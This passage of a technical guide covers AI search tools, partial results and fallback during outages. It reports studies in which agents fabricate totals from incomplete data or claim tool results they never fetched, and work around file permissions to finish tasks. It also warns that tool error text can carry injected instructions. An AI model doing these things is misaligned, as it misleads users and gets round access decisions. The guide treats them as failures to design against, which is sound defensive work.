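According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript software kit, the kit does not check a result against its schema when the error flag is true. For a partial result, it is therefore better to leave the flag false and make the completeness status a required field. The tool should also put the warning in the result's text, before the invoices, in case an application ignores structured content or cuts off long results.

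### A result record

A search tool can describe the outcome of each call with one of five statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every source in the search responded, the tool cut nothing off, and there were matches | All 40 invoices |
| Empty | Every source responded and nothing matched | A quarter without contractors |
| Partial | Part of the search failed, or the tool cut the results short | 30 of the 40 invoices |
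| Denied | The permission check finished and refused the call | A search of payroll records |
| Failed | No source responded, or the permission check could not finish | The finance server is down |

A tool should report a search as empty only if the search completed and found nothing. In the Hibernate case, one shard found nothing and the other failed, so the right status was partial, with no results so far. The tool should also distinguish denied from failed. If the permission service is down, the search has to fail closed, but the tool should report the status as failed, because a denied status would lead Priya to request access she already has.

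The status alone does not tell the model what is missing. Pan, in *No Results Is Not Absence*, lists four reasons why a search may wrongly come back empty: it covered the wrong collection, the query was badly formed, the index was out of date, or a permission filter removed the match. Pan recommends that tools return the scope of the search, the query they actually ran, the age of the index, and whether they examined every candidate. A record for Priya's search could look like this:

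| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | Partial |
| Query as run | Contractor invoices, 1 July to 30 September |
| Sources searched | Finance index, partitions 1, 2 and 4 |
| Sources missing | Finance index, partition 3 (timed out) |
| Results returned | 30 |
| Total matches | At least 30, exact number unknown |
| Cut-off | None |
| Index last updated | 02:00 today |
| Retry | May help |
| Access | Covers only documents you may read |

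From the record, the assistant can tell Priya that the invoices it found total $300,000 and that one of the four partitions did not respond. The record does not include the figure of 40 invoices because the tool cannot count the invoices in the partition that timed out.

The age of the index does not change the status, since the tool usually cannot detect what has arrived since the last update. The age still matters if Priya asks about an invoice that Tom sent this morning. The retry field depends on the cause of the failure. A timeout may clear by itself, but a query that is too complex will fail again, and after hitting a page limit the agent should request the next page instead. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that blind retries work better on faults that clear within one or two calls.

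Ordinary code should fill in the record from the search engine's response, and every later layer should preserve it. If the assistant combines an invoice search with a ticket search, the combined result is complete only if both searches were. If a source does not report whether its results are complete, the tool should mark completeness as unknown, because assuming success would hide any partial failure.

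The partial status deserves the most care, because *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that partial data led agents to invent answers, while outright denials led them to admit failure. But people stop reading warnings that appear too often, so the application can keep the full record available and show Priya only the gaps that could change her answer. If she asks for the total of her invoices, for example, it can leave out a timeout in the ticket system.

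### Which failures to disclose, and to whom

A full account of a search can reveal documents that the user is not allowed to know about. If the record included "12 results withheld", Priya would learn that hidden documents matched her question. If she then searched for Tom's name with the word "termination" and the record showed one withheld result, she could guess that the company was planning to end his contract.

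Pan suggests a flag that shows whether a permission filter removed anything, without a count or a list. This reveals less, but each search still gives the user a yes-or-no answer about hidden documents, and twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). The access line in Priya's record avoids this leak because it is the same for every search. It does not prevent the leaks through response times and relevance scores that Espiritu and Cash found.

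A fixed notice is less helpful when a permission is wrong. If the system has mislabelled five of Priya's invoices, she can't tell from the notice that they exist. Administrators can look for such errors in a restricted log of what the filter removed, and if a total seems too low, Priya can ask them to check. The number of removed documents should not reach the model, because the model could repeat it in an answer.

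Different people can therefore receive different details:

| What happened | Priya and the model | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| A source in her search timed out | The source and the likely effect | The full error |
| A source outside her permissions is down | Nothing, since her search does not include it | The source and the full error |
| The permission filter removed results | The fixed notice | The number removed |
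| The system refused a tool that she knows about | That she lacks access to it | The rule that refused the call |
| She asked for a specific document that she may not read | The same reply as for a document that does not exist | The document and the refusal |
| A detector withheld a ticket that she may read | That one ticket is missing | The ticket and the reason |

Some honest mistakes are harder to fix when a tool replies "not found" both for documents that do not exist and for documents the user is not allowed to see. If Priya follows an old link to a contract and gets this reply, she cannot tell whether someone deleted the contract or changed her permissions. For ordinary project files, an operator may prefer to tell her that she needs access, and use the identical reply only where a document's existence is itself confidential.

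### Error messages as a source of leaks and instructions

Helpful error messages can also leak information. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's guide to errors, a tool that cannot find a note returns the identifiers of all the notes it has, so that the model can choose a valid one. In a collection with permissions, the tool would have to leave out any note that the caller may not read. Elasticsearch's failure details can include an index name and a server's network address, as in the response shown in *How to recreate shard failure*. An index called "contractor-terminations" would reveal its subject to anyone who saw the error.

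Error text from outside is also untrusted. When a tool's code throws an exception, the TypeScript kit passes the exception's message to the model as text. Part of that message may come from another company's service that the tool called, or from a document that an outsider wrote. Like any retrieved text, it could contain an injected instruction. Such an instruction may look natural in an error, because the Model Context Protocol advises developers to use error messages to tell the model how to recover.

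The tool layer can reduce both risks by translating outside errors into a short list of its own codes, such as "timeout" or "invalid date", and keeping the original text in a restricted log. This loses some useful detail. A model that receives only "invalid date" may try several wrong formats, so the developer should include the correct format in the message. If the tool layer has to pass on an unfamiliar error in full, it should label the text as untrusted so that the flow rules still apply to later calls.

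## What agents do with incomplete results

If a tool hides a partial failure, the agent may still notice that something is missing. For example, Priya's assistant could see that a regular supplier has no invoices, then search again or warn her that the total may be too low. Researchers study this through fault injection, where they break a tool call on purpose and observe what the agent does next. In several experiments from 2026, agents usually reacted to an explicit error but often treated incomplete data as complete.

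### 2,100 runs with broken tools

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task had a known answer and a second way to reach it. In each run, the researchers set one of nine fault types to interfere with a particular call. Most types produced an error, such as a timeout or a refused permission. Others returned damaged data. In partial success, the tool returned a plausible result that was cut short or otherwise degraded. The researchers tested every suitable combination of task and fault three times per model, for a total of 2,100 runs.

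A separate model compared the final answers with the correct ones. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact:

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
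| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but more than three times as many fabricated ones. An operator who compared only correct answers would miss this difference.

In one case, a tool returned only half of the rows, so an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. This answer misleads its reader just as much as an invented one, though "fabrication" is a harsh word for adding up real figures. Priya's total of $300,000 would be the same kind of mistake.

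The results also depended on the fault. These are the figures for five of the nine types, with all four agents combined:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |

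Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation has other causes.

The 38.3% figure probably understates how often agents fabricate when they receive partial data. In 17 of the 324 partial-success runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the call returned a single row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

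### Changing only the content

These faults differ in more than the data they return. For instance, a second attempt may clear a timeout but not a refused permission. To control for this, Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same call in the same way each time and changed only the content of the reply. For Priya's search, the three replies would be 30 of her 40 invoices, an empty list, and a message that the invoices are unavailable.

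| Content of the reply | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Telling agents explicitly that access was denied hardly changed how often they admitted failure, but they gave more correct answers and fewer fabricated ones, presumably because they looked for the second route to the answer. A clear failure message can therefore help agents complete tasks as well as admit when they cannot.

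The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a denial. The smaller Llama model did so in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial.

### Acceptance on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabricated answers to silent ingestion, their term for agents accepting damaged data the first time they receive it and building an answer on it. Agents may instead retry a failing call, accumulate misleading material and eventually make something up, but the retry counts are evidence against this. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried such a call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs.

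This comparison is weaker than it looks. A call that returns partial data does not visibly fail, so runs with such calls tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated the damaged call itself. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. This fits the explanation, but the other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

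The researchers also removed the reasoning that the agents normally write before acting. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Written reasoning apparently gives an agent a chance to question a result before using it, although the agents often missed the problem even with reasoning.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar gap between visible and invisible faults in 1,920 runs with six models. Agents treated a result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but 58.8% when it returned a well-formed but wrong value, such as a list missing one item. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

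In Kraishan's experiment, by contrast, reasoning versions of three models noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The two experiments are hard to compare because Kraishan judged agents by what they wrote after a result, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. Still, an operator cannot assume that a reasoning model will catch incomplete results.

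The wrong values in Kraishan's tests had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. A value that the agent only reads can change its report without changing anything else. The report is what a search assistant produces, so a test that checked only the final state would miss Priya's wrong total.

### Honesty instructions and supervising models

The simplest remedy is to instruct agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that they did not obtain from a tool. When Kaynar and colleagues did this, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with almost no loss of correct answers. They fell from 15% to 6% after refused permissions but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data. The instruction does not help when the agent has not noticed that anything is missing.

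Kraishan tried a different instruction, asking agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. In tests with two versions of one Claude model, the detection rate for invisible faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Instructions can help when the data looks wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark whose faults include impossible values such as a negative stock count. With a prompt that warned about tool failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a temporary fault of this kind rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. The prompt would probably help Priya less, because nothing about 30 genuine invoices looks impossible.

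Kaynar and colleagues also tested a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error appeared, it reviewed each step and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main values appeared in the tool results and recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. The supervising model then checked some answers to see whether they addressed the original question. In an early version, the model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

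Across all faults, the improved system raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Reviewing the steps added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. With partial data, however, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs, the supervising model never acted because only an error would trigger it, and none appeared. The checks on the answer have the same weakness. Priya's $300,000 is the sum of the 30 invoices the assistant received, so a recalculation would confirm the wrong total.

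### A notice from the tool

When nothing in the data shows that it is incomplete, the tool has to notify the model, since the tool can find out how many partitions responded. The result record proposed earlier would carry this information. This is an inference from the experiments. Kaynar and colleagues did not test partial data with a notice of what was missing, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

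Other studies suggest what such a notice should contain and where it should appear. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated office tasks. Most of the search tools returned at most five results, and this limit was in their descriptions. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, but leading models still occasionally treated five results as the full set. A tool's description is the same for every search, so the agent has to work out whether the limit affected a particular search. A notice in the result would remove that step.

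Advice on what to do next may also help. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 coding-agent runs in which software shortened tool output 518 times. When the notice that output had been shortened suggested a step such as narrowing the query, the agent's next action was such a step 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice gave no advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and other differences between the cases could explain part of the gap. The records also do not show whether the agents found the missing content.

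Notices can get lost when one agent searches on behalf of another. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that searched the web themselves with agents that sent questions to helpers and received only their final answers. When a website refused access to a page, agents that searched directly answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for those that used helpers.

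The researchers then told the helpers to report every page they could not open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, this raised GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached by searching directly. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 73% to 64%, so reporting failures does not guarantee better answers. The helper models wrote these reports themselves, whereas ordinary code could fill in a search tool's record the same way every time.

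A notice may also be accurate but unimportant. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) examined a flag that shows when software has shortened a model's input. The flag appeared in every case where the cut removed the decisive passage, but only 33.3% of the flagged inputs had lost it. That percentage depends on the test's design. Rejecting every flagged input would discard many usable ones, so it makes more sense to reread the text with a higher length limit or by another method.

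### Outcome Monitors

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents software that flags suspicious tool results. The software learns rules from runs without faults, for example that a price is always positive or that an order's status comes from a fixed list. When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result unchanged and attaches a notice that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, including the original one. The agent can ignore the notice.

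On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, four models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it, although the agents' prompt already included an instruction to inspect unexpected results. Most of the benefit came from the list of tools in the warning. In a separate test, a warning without the list did not improve completion, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points.

For Priya's assistant, this is a reason to keep the retry field in the result record. But Panthi and Abdelfattah measured completed tasks, not whether a bare warning led the agent to tell the user about the gap. Such a warning could still be valuable if it led the assistant to tell Priya.

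The monitor also misses many faults. It detected about 46% of faults in a set modelled on real incidents, and the agents completed no more tasks than they did without it. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke rules about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text. On tasks without faults, its false alarms did no harm overall, although five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

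Thirty genuine invoices would pass all the rules described above, since every amount is positive and every date is valid. If the search tool reported how many partitions had responded, an operator could add a rule comparing this number with the total. The monitor would then need the same information from the tool as a direct notice would.

### How closely the tests resemble company search

Three of the four agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment were small or older models. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), which gave agents empty or incomplete results marked as successful, also used models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. Newer models may notice more gaps, but Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models still had the problem in mid-2026. Without the warning prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of ToolMaze tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when a tool returned a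 wrong value without an error.

Most of the services were simulated, and the researchers chose where the faults occurred, so the 38.3% figure does not estimate how often real searches mislead people. Singh and colleagues' audit of ToolUniverse covered real tools, but it concentrated on suspected failures and cannot be used to estimate this either.

The final outcome also may not show whether a later tool call gave the agent the true data. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that this can happen in one run but not in another with the same fault and outcome. An agent that seems to have recovered may simply have received the right data later.

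*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) shows that having a second route to the answer can matter when tool results are incomplete. The paper studied an agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems, whose software had cut off about a third of all tool results before the model received them. In a controlled test where the agent could find the answer another way, it was correct in all 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but it made 28% more tool calls with the cuts. On a larger case from a real deployment, it was correct in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them, which is too few runs to settle how much the cuts affect accuracy. If Priya's missing invoices exist only in the partition that timed out, extra calls to other sources will not find them.

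Of these studies, only Stojanovska and colleagues' used live web search, and the failures it examined were pages that would not open. Searches that return only some of the matching documents are more relevant here, and an operator could test them by disabling one partition of a test index and asking questions with known totals. Running the test with and without a notice that results are incomplete would show how often the assistant discloses the gap and how often it answers correctly.

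### Recovery by widening access

Sometimes an agent can recover by removing the restriction that stopped it. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed this on 24 tasks that involved a refused permission, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The smaller Llama model's share rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

In this experiment, the refused permission was an artificial fault, so unlocking the file counted as a success. In a company, a refusal usually reflects someone's decision. If Priya's assistant could unlock the 8,000 chunks she is not allowed to read, it might complete more tasks by giving her other people's documents. A mistake and a deliberate restriction can produce the same error message, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart.

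The difference between the two models also suggests that this risk grows as agents become more capable. In Anthropic's report on unintended actions, Claude models similarly worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. The tool layer should therefore not give a search agent any tool, command line or credential that can change permissions. Priya can ask an administrator to correct a mistaken refusal, and the administrator can check whether she should have access.

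A benchmark that tests recovery from incomplete results and counts every correct answer as a success rewards an agent for unlocking a file, even if doing so would be a security breach at work. Developers who counted these cases separately would avoid selecting agents for their ability to widen their own access.

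## Answering when tools are unavailable

An agent that cannot reach a tool should not work around the permission rules, but the system still has to respond to the user. The way it responds without tool calls is its no-tool path. The software could run one fixed search in advance, or the system could say plainly that it cannot answer. Early retrieval systems had such a path by design, because the software searched before every answer. Developers can remove it without noticing when they turn search into a tool.

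### How adding tools can remove a working path

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls the older design "2-step RAG" and the newer one, in which the model decides when and how to search, "agentic RAG". It rates 2-step RAG high on control and low on flexibility, and agentic RAG the reverse. The extra flexibility adds dependencies, because the model must support tool calls and decide to make one, and the service behind each call must be working.

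Earlier versions of Open WebUI, a chat application that organisations can run on their own servers, automatically searched the documents attached to a model and put the relevant passages into the conversation. According to Open WebUI's *Knowledge*, this automatic search stops when an administrator turns on native function calling, and the model has to call a search tool instead. An assistant with the staff handbook attached may then answer without reading it. The guide suggests telling the model to search, turning native calling off, or inserting the whole document into every message.

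Native calling has since become the default. Open WebUI no longer supports the older mode, and recommends that anyone who has trouble with native calling switch to a model that is better at calling tools. That is sensible advice when a model calls tools badly, but it doesn't help when the search tool is down.

### Skipped, ignored and needless calls

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested how reliably 19 models call a tool when they need one and use what it returns. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, such as a different share price. In the other 250, the model had the same tools but should have answered directly. These are the results for five models:

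| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Correct when no tool was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. Skipping the tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. If Priya's assistant skipped its search, it would answer without any of her invoices. Models may skip less often when a question is plainly about private records, so these rates do not carry over directly to company search. A fixed search avoids the problem because the software runs it whether or not the model calls it.

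Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are about the same size, but their scores on the tasks that needed no tool differ by 89 percentage points. The Llama model made a needless call in 77.7% of these tasks, and Soni counted every such call as a failure. This habit makes an outage worse, because a model that always calls a tool first may fail on questions it could have answered without one, such as what "net 30" means on an invoice.

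Two other models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that required them, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The software that parses Mistral-7B's calls may be partly responsible for its lack of valid calls. The wording of an answer is still poor evidence that a search took place, and an operator should check the tool layer's log instead.

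### The arithmetic of a second path

Suppose an answer needs five calls to different services, and each call works 98% of the time independently of the others. All five succeed only 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵). Now add a second path that works 90% of the time and fails independently of the first. Priya gets no answer only if both fail, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.904) × (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.990

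A second path that is no more reliable than the first cuts failures from 9.6% to about 1%.

The paths are no longer independent if they share a weak point, and part of the gain disappears. Suppose one of the five calls goes to the document index, and the second path searches the same index. Let c be the availability of the index, and p and q the availability of the two paths. The chance that at least one works becomes

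c × [1 − (1 − p/c) × (1 − q/c)] = 0.98 × [1 − (1 − 0.922) × (1 − 0.918)] ≈ 0.974

Failures rise from 1% to 2.6% because both paths depend on the same index. Neither path works while the index is down, so improving the rest of the second path cannot raise the overall success rate above 98%. If the second path fails whenever the first one does, the overall rate stays at 90.4%.

Google's general rule is that a service cannot be available for more of the time than all its critical dependencies are available at once. Its engineers therefore want each dependency to offer one more nine than the service, so a service that aims for 99.99% availability needs dependencies that reach 99.999%.

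Shared dependencies are easy to overlook. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 2017 incident that logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Google's teams had expected to manage incidents through the company's own chat and video services, which were a bad choice for a login failure. Avoiding shared dependencies takes deliberate work. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, runs copies of its infrastructure services in physically separate groups of data centres, and these copies share almost nothing.

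Priya's company could similarly keep a keyword index on separate servers from its vector index. But it cannot make the two search paths fully independent, because any path that returns private documents needs a working permission check.

### Five ways to respond

The possible no-tool paths run roughly from the most informative to the least:

| Path | What it needs | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
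| Fixed search before generation | Index, permission check and any model | A few documents contain the answer |
| Keyword search | Keyword index and permission check | The user can work from a list of documents |
| Dated cached answer | Saved answer and permission check | The facts change slowly and the user sees the date |
| Model's own knowledge, labelled as such | Any model | The question is about stable public facts |
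| Statement that it cannot answer | Only the application | No other path suits the question |

Suppose Priya's assistant can't call tools, but the index and the model still work. The application can send her question to the index and give the model the ten closest chunks. If all ten are her invoices, they add up to $100,000, but the correct total is $400,000. This fixed search is therefore fine for finding the notice period in Tom's contract but unsafe for calculating a total. For common questions about costs, a developer could prepare a query that selects every matching invoice by date and type, and have ordinary code add them up to get the correct total.

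If the model itself is down, Priya can still find her invoices with a keyword search. She has to add up the 40 amounts herself, and a search for "contractor" may miss an invoice that says "freelance". But she can work directly from the invoices without relying on a model's summary.

If both indexes are down, the application may have a saved answer. For example, Priya may have asked the same question on 2 October, before the last two invoices arrived, and the answer was $380,000. With the date attached, that figure is good enough for a rough budget but not for closing the accounts. Before showing it, the application has to check that she is still allowed to read the invoices used to calculate it.

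The model can't answer this question from its own knowledge, because it has never had access to Priya's invoices. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on questions about a fictional world, which they could not have answered from general knowledge. Without retrieval, both scored close to the minimum. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, and its wrong answers named people and places that exist elsewhere in that world. A more capable model may therefore give Priya a more believable wrong total.

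For well-known facts, a model's own knowledge can be better than a weak search. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports tests in which a model was about six percentage points more accurate without documents than with retrieved ones, although the comparison is not exact because the model needed different instructions when it had no documents. When it received only irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer many of the questions without documents, because its instructions limited it to the passages provided. Developers who want an application to use the model's own knowledge have to change those instructions and label the answers as coming from the model.

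When nothing else is suitable, the application can display a fixed message: "I can't reach the finance records, so I can't give you last quarter's contractor costs." The message needs neither a model nor an index. The system should skip any path that does not suit the question, so if Priya has no saved answer and both indexes are down, she should get this message straight away rather than a guess from the model.

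### When models admit that the documents are not enough

A fixed search gives the model whatever it finds, and someone or something has to notice when the results are not enough. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that the search itself gives no signal when the answer is missing from the index.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. They found that when the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer.

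A simple instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions and gave them material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and admit any gaps reduced these figures to 0% and 6%. The remaining errors were subtler. For example, one answer gave 6.5 as the required test score, when the material gave it as the requirement for most programmes. This was a pilot with 30 cases, and a stricter judging model found more of these overstatements than the original judge.

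The instruction works less well when the documents seem to contain the answer. Chen and colleagues gave 12 models questions with passages that were on the right subject but lacked a necessary fact, and told them to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered. All 12 were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

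Vague information can make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. In *CLADE* (2026), some passages gave only the general category of an answer, such as a family of diseases rather than the specific disease. Models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often with these passages than with passages that gave no hint, and an instruction to abstain did not prevent this. If the invoices were unavailable but a budget report mentioned "six-figure contractor costs", Priya's assistant might likewise make up an exact number.

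False information is harder still. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on the same questions with different sets of passages. With an instruction to abstain, they answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage contained a fluent but wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. A stricter method also asked the model the question without any documents, and abstained if the two answers conflicted:

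| Method | Answered when a passage was wrong | Answered when the passages were good |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Comparison with the model's own answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |

The comparison prevented most of the wrong answers but also blocked most of the useful ones. It would work especially badly for Priya's question, since the model has no knowledge of her invoices to compare with. Larger models also abstain too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 25.9% of cases where it had enough information to answer.

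Chen and colleagues propose checking the evidence before the main model writes anything. Their system, RINSE, combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages from the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check takes about 37 milliseconds and is accurate enough to trigger another search, but it makes too many errors to be the only safeguard on a financial total.

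Agents must also recognise when their tools cannot do the job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should complete one version and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the tools were inadequate from the start, but only about 56% when a tool failed during the task. In 19.7% of all runs where the agent should have declined, it went ahead and gave the user a confident wrong result.

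The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so this gap does not prove that a missing tool is safer than a broken one, but it does suggest a simple precaution for Priya's employer. When the finance search is known to be down, the application can remove it from the model's list of tools and tell the model that the search is unavailable, instead of letting the model call it and fail.

### Amazon's case against fallback

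AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, and argues that it often makes an outage worse. Amazon almost never uses it.

In the main example, from around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show shipping speeds for every product. The web servers got this information from a cache because the underlying database could not handle all the requests. If the cache failed, they queried the database directly. This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The sudden load locked up the database, and every page on the site stopped loading. Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database, also stopped. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

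According to AWS, engineers struggle to test a fallback because they cannot easily reproduce the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines failing together. Bugs can therefore stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The fallback can also fail, and it usually has some disadvantage, since otherwise the system would always use it. AWS argues that engineers usually gain more by making the main path reliable than by adding a fallback.

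If a search assistant's vector index fails on a Monday morning, questions from thousands of employees could move to the keyword index within a minute. If that index runs on the finance department's database, the extra load could stop the company from paying its suppliers.

### Keeping the second path in daily use

AWS accepts that some systems need a fallback, and advises running it in production as often as possible so that it becomes as reliable as the main path. A company could send 1% of ordinary questions through the fixed search and compare the results with the agent's. At 10,000 questions a day, that gives 100 daily tests under real conditions. The tests have to take the same path as users' questions. Google describes an outage of its calendar service in which plenty of testing had not helped, because the tests took a different path from real use.

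The company could go further and run the fixed search before every answer, then let the model call tools if it needs more. The system would no longer have to switch to a rarely used mode during an outage, because the first search would already have run. This adds a search to each question and gives the model more text to read. The added passages can also interfere with prompt caching, in which providers charge less for text that stays the same at the start of each request, so the application should put them at the end.

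Reduced service can work well when engineers plan and test it. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains that Google Search covers a smaller part of its index when overloaded, and that engineers test the system beyond its rated capacity. Partial coverage suits web search, but an assistant that calculated Priya's total from partial data would have to report the gap in its result record.

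AWS's objections are weakest against the simplest option, a fixed message, which adds almost no load and contains little code that could go wrong. AWS often prefers to return an error and let the calling program decide what to do, and an honest refusal likewise lets Priya decide. A reasonable design for her employer is a fixed search that runs every day, with a plain message if the search fails. Keyword search and saved answers are worth adding only if the company will test them regularly and limit the load they can create.

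### Keeping the permission checks during an outage

When a tool is unavailable, a fallback path is acceptable only if it applies the same permission checks as the main one, denies access when it cannot run them, and shows the user which path produced the answer.

Rarely used code is a security risk as well as a reliability risk. The company's old fixed search may have been written when the assistant used a service account. If nobody has updated it, an outage would let Priya search all 10,000 chunks instead of the 2,000 she may read, and she could receive the company-wide total of $2.6 million without any error message. The scope can also change less obviously. In Open WebUI's native mode, a model with no attached documents can search every knowledge base the user may access, whereas attaching a knowledge base limits the model to it. A company that switches modes during an outage should check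 what each mode can search.

The search has to fail closed when the permission check is unavailable, which means denying access. If it carried on without the check, anyone who could overload the permission service would gain access to the 8,000 chunks that Priya is not allowed to read, so attackers would have a reason to cause an outage. This requirement can conflict with advice about reliability. Google lists "failing open", which means carrying on without the failed component, among the ways to cope with an unreliable dependency, and that is reasonable for a service that personalises a home page.

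So when the permission service is down, the fixed search, the keyword search and the saved answer must all withhold private documents. Priya can still ask about public documents or general knowledge, but her question about contractor costs gets the fixed message. A clear refusal at least makes the agent less likely to give a false total, since *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents usually admitted failure when they were denied permission.

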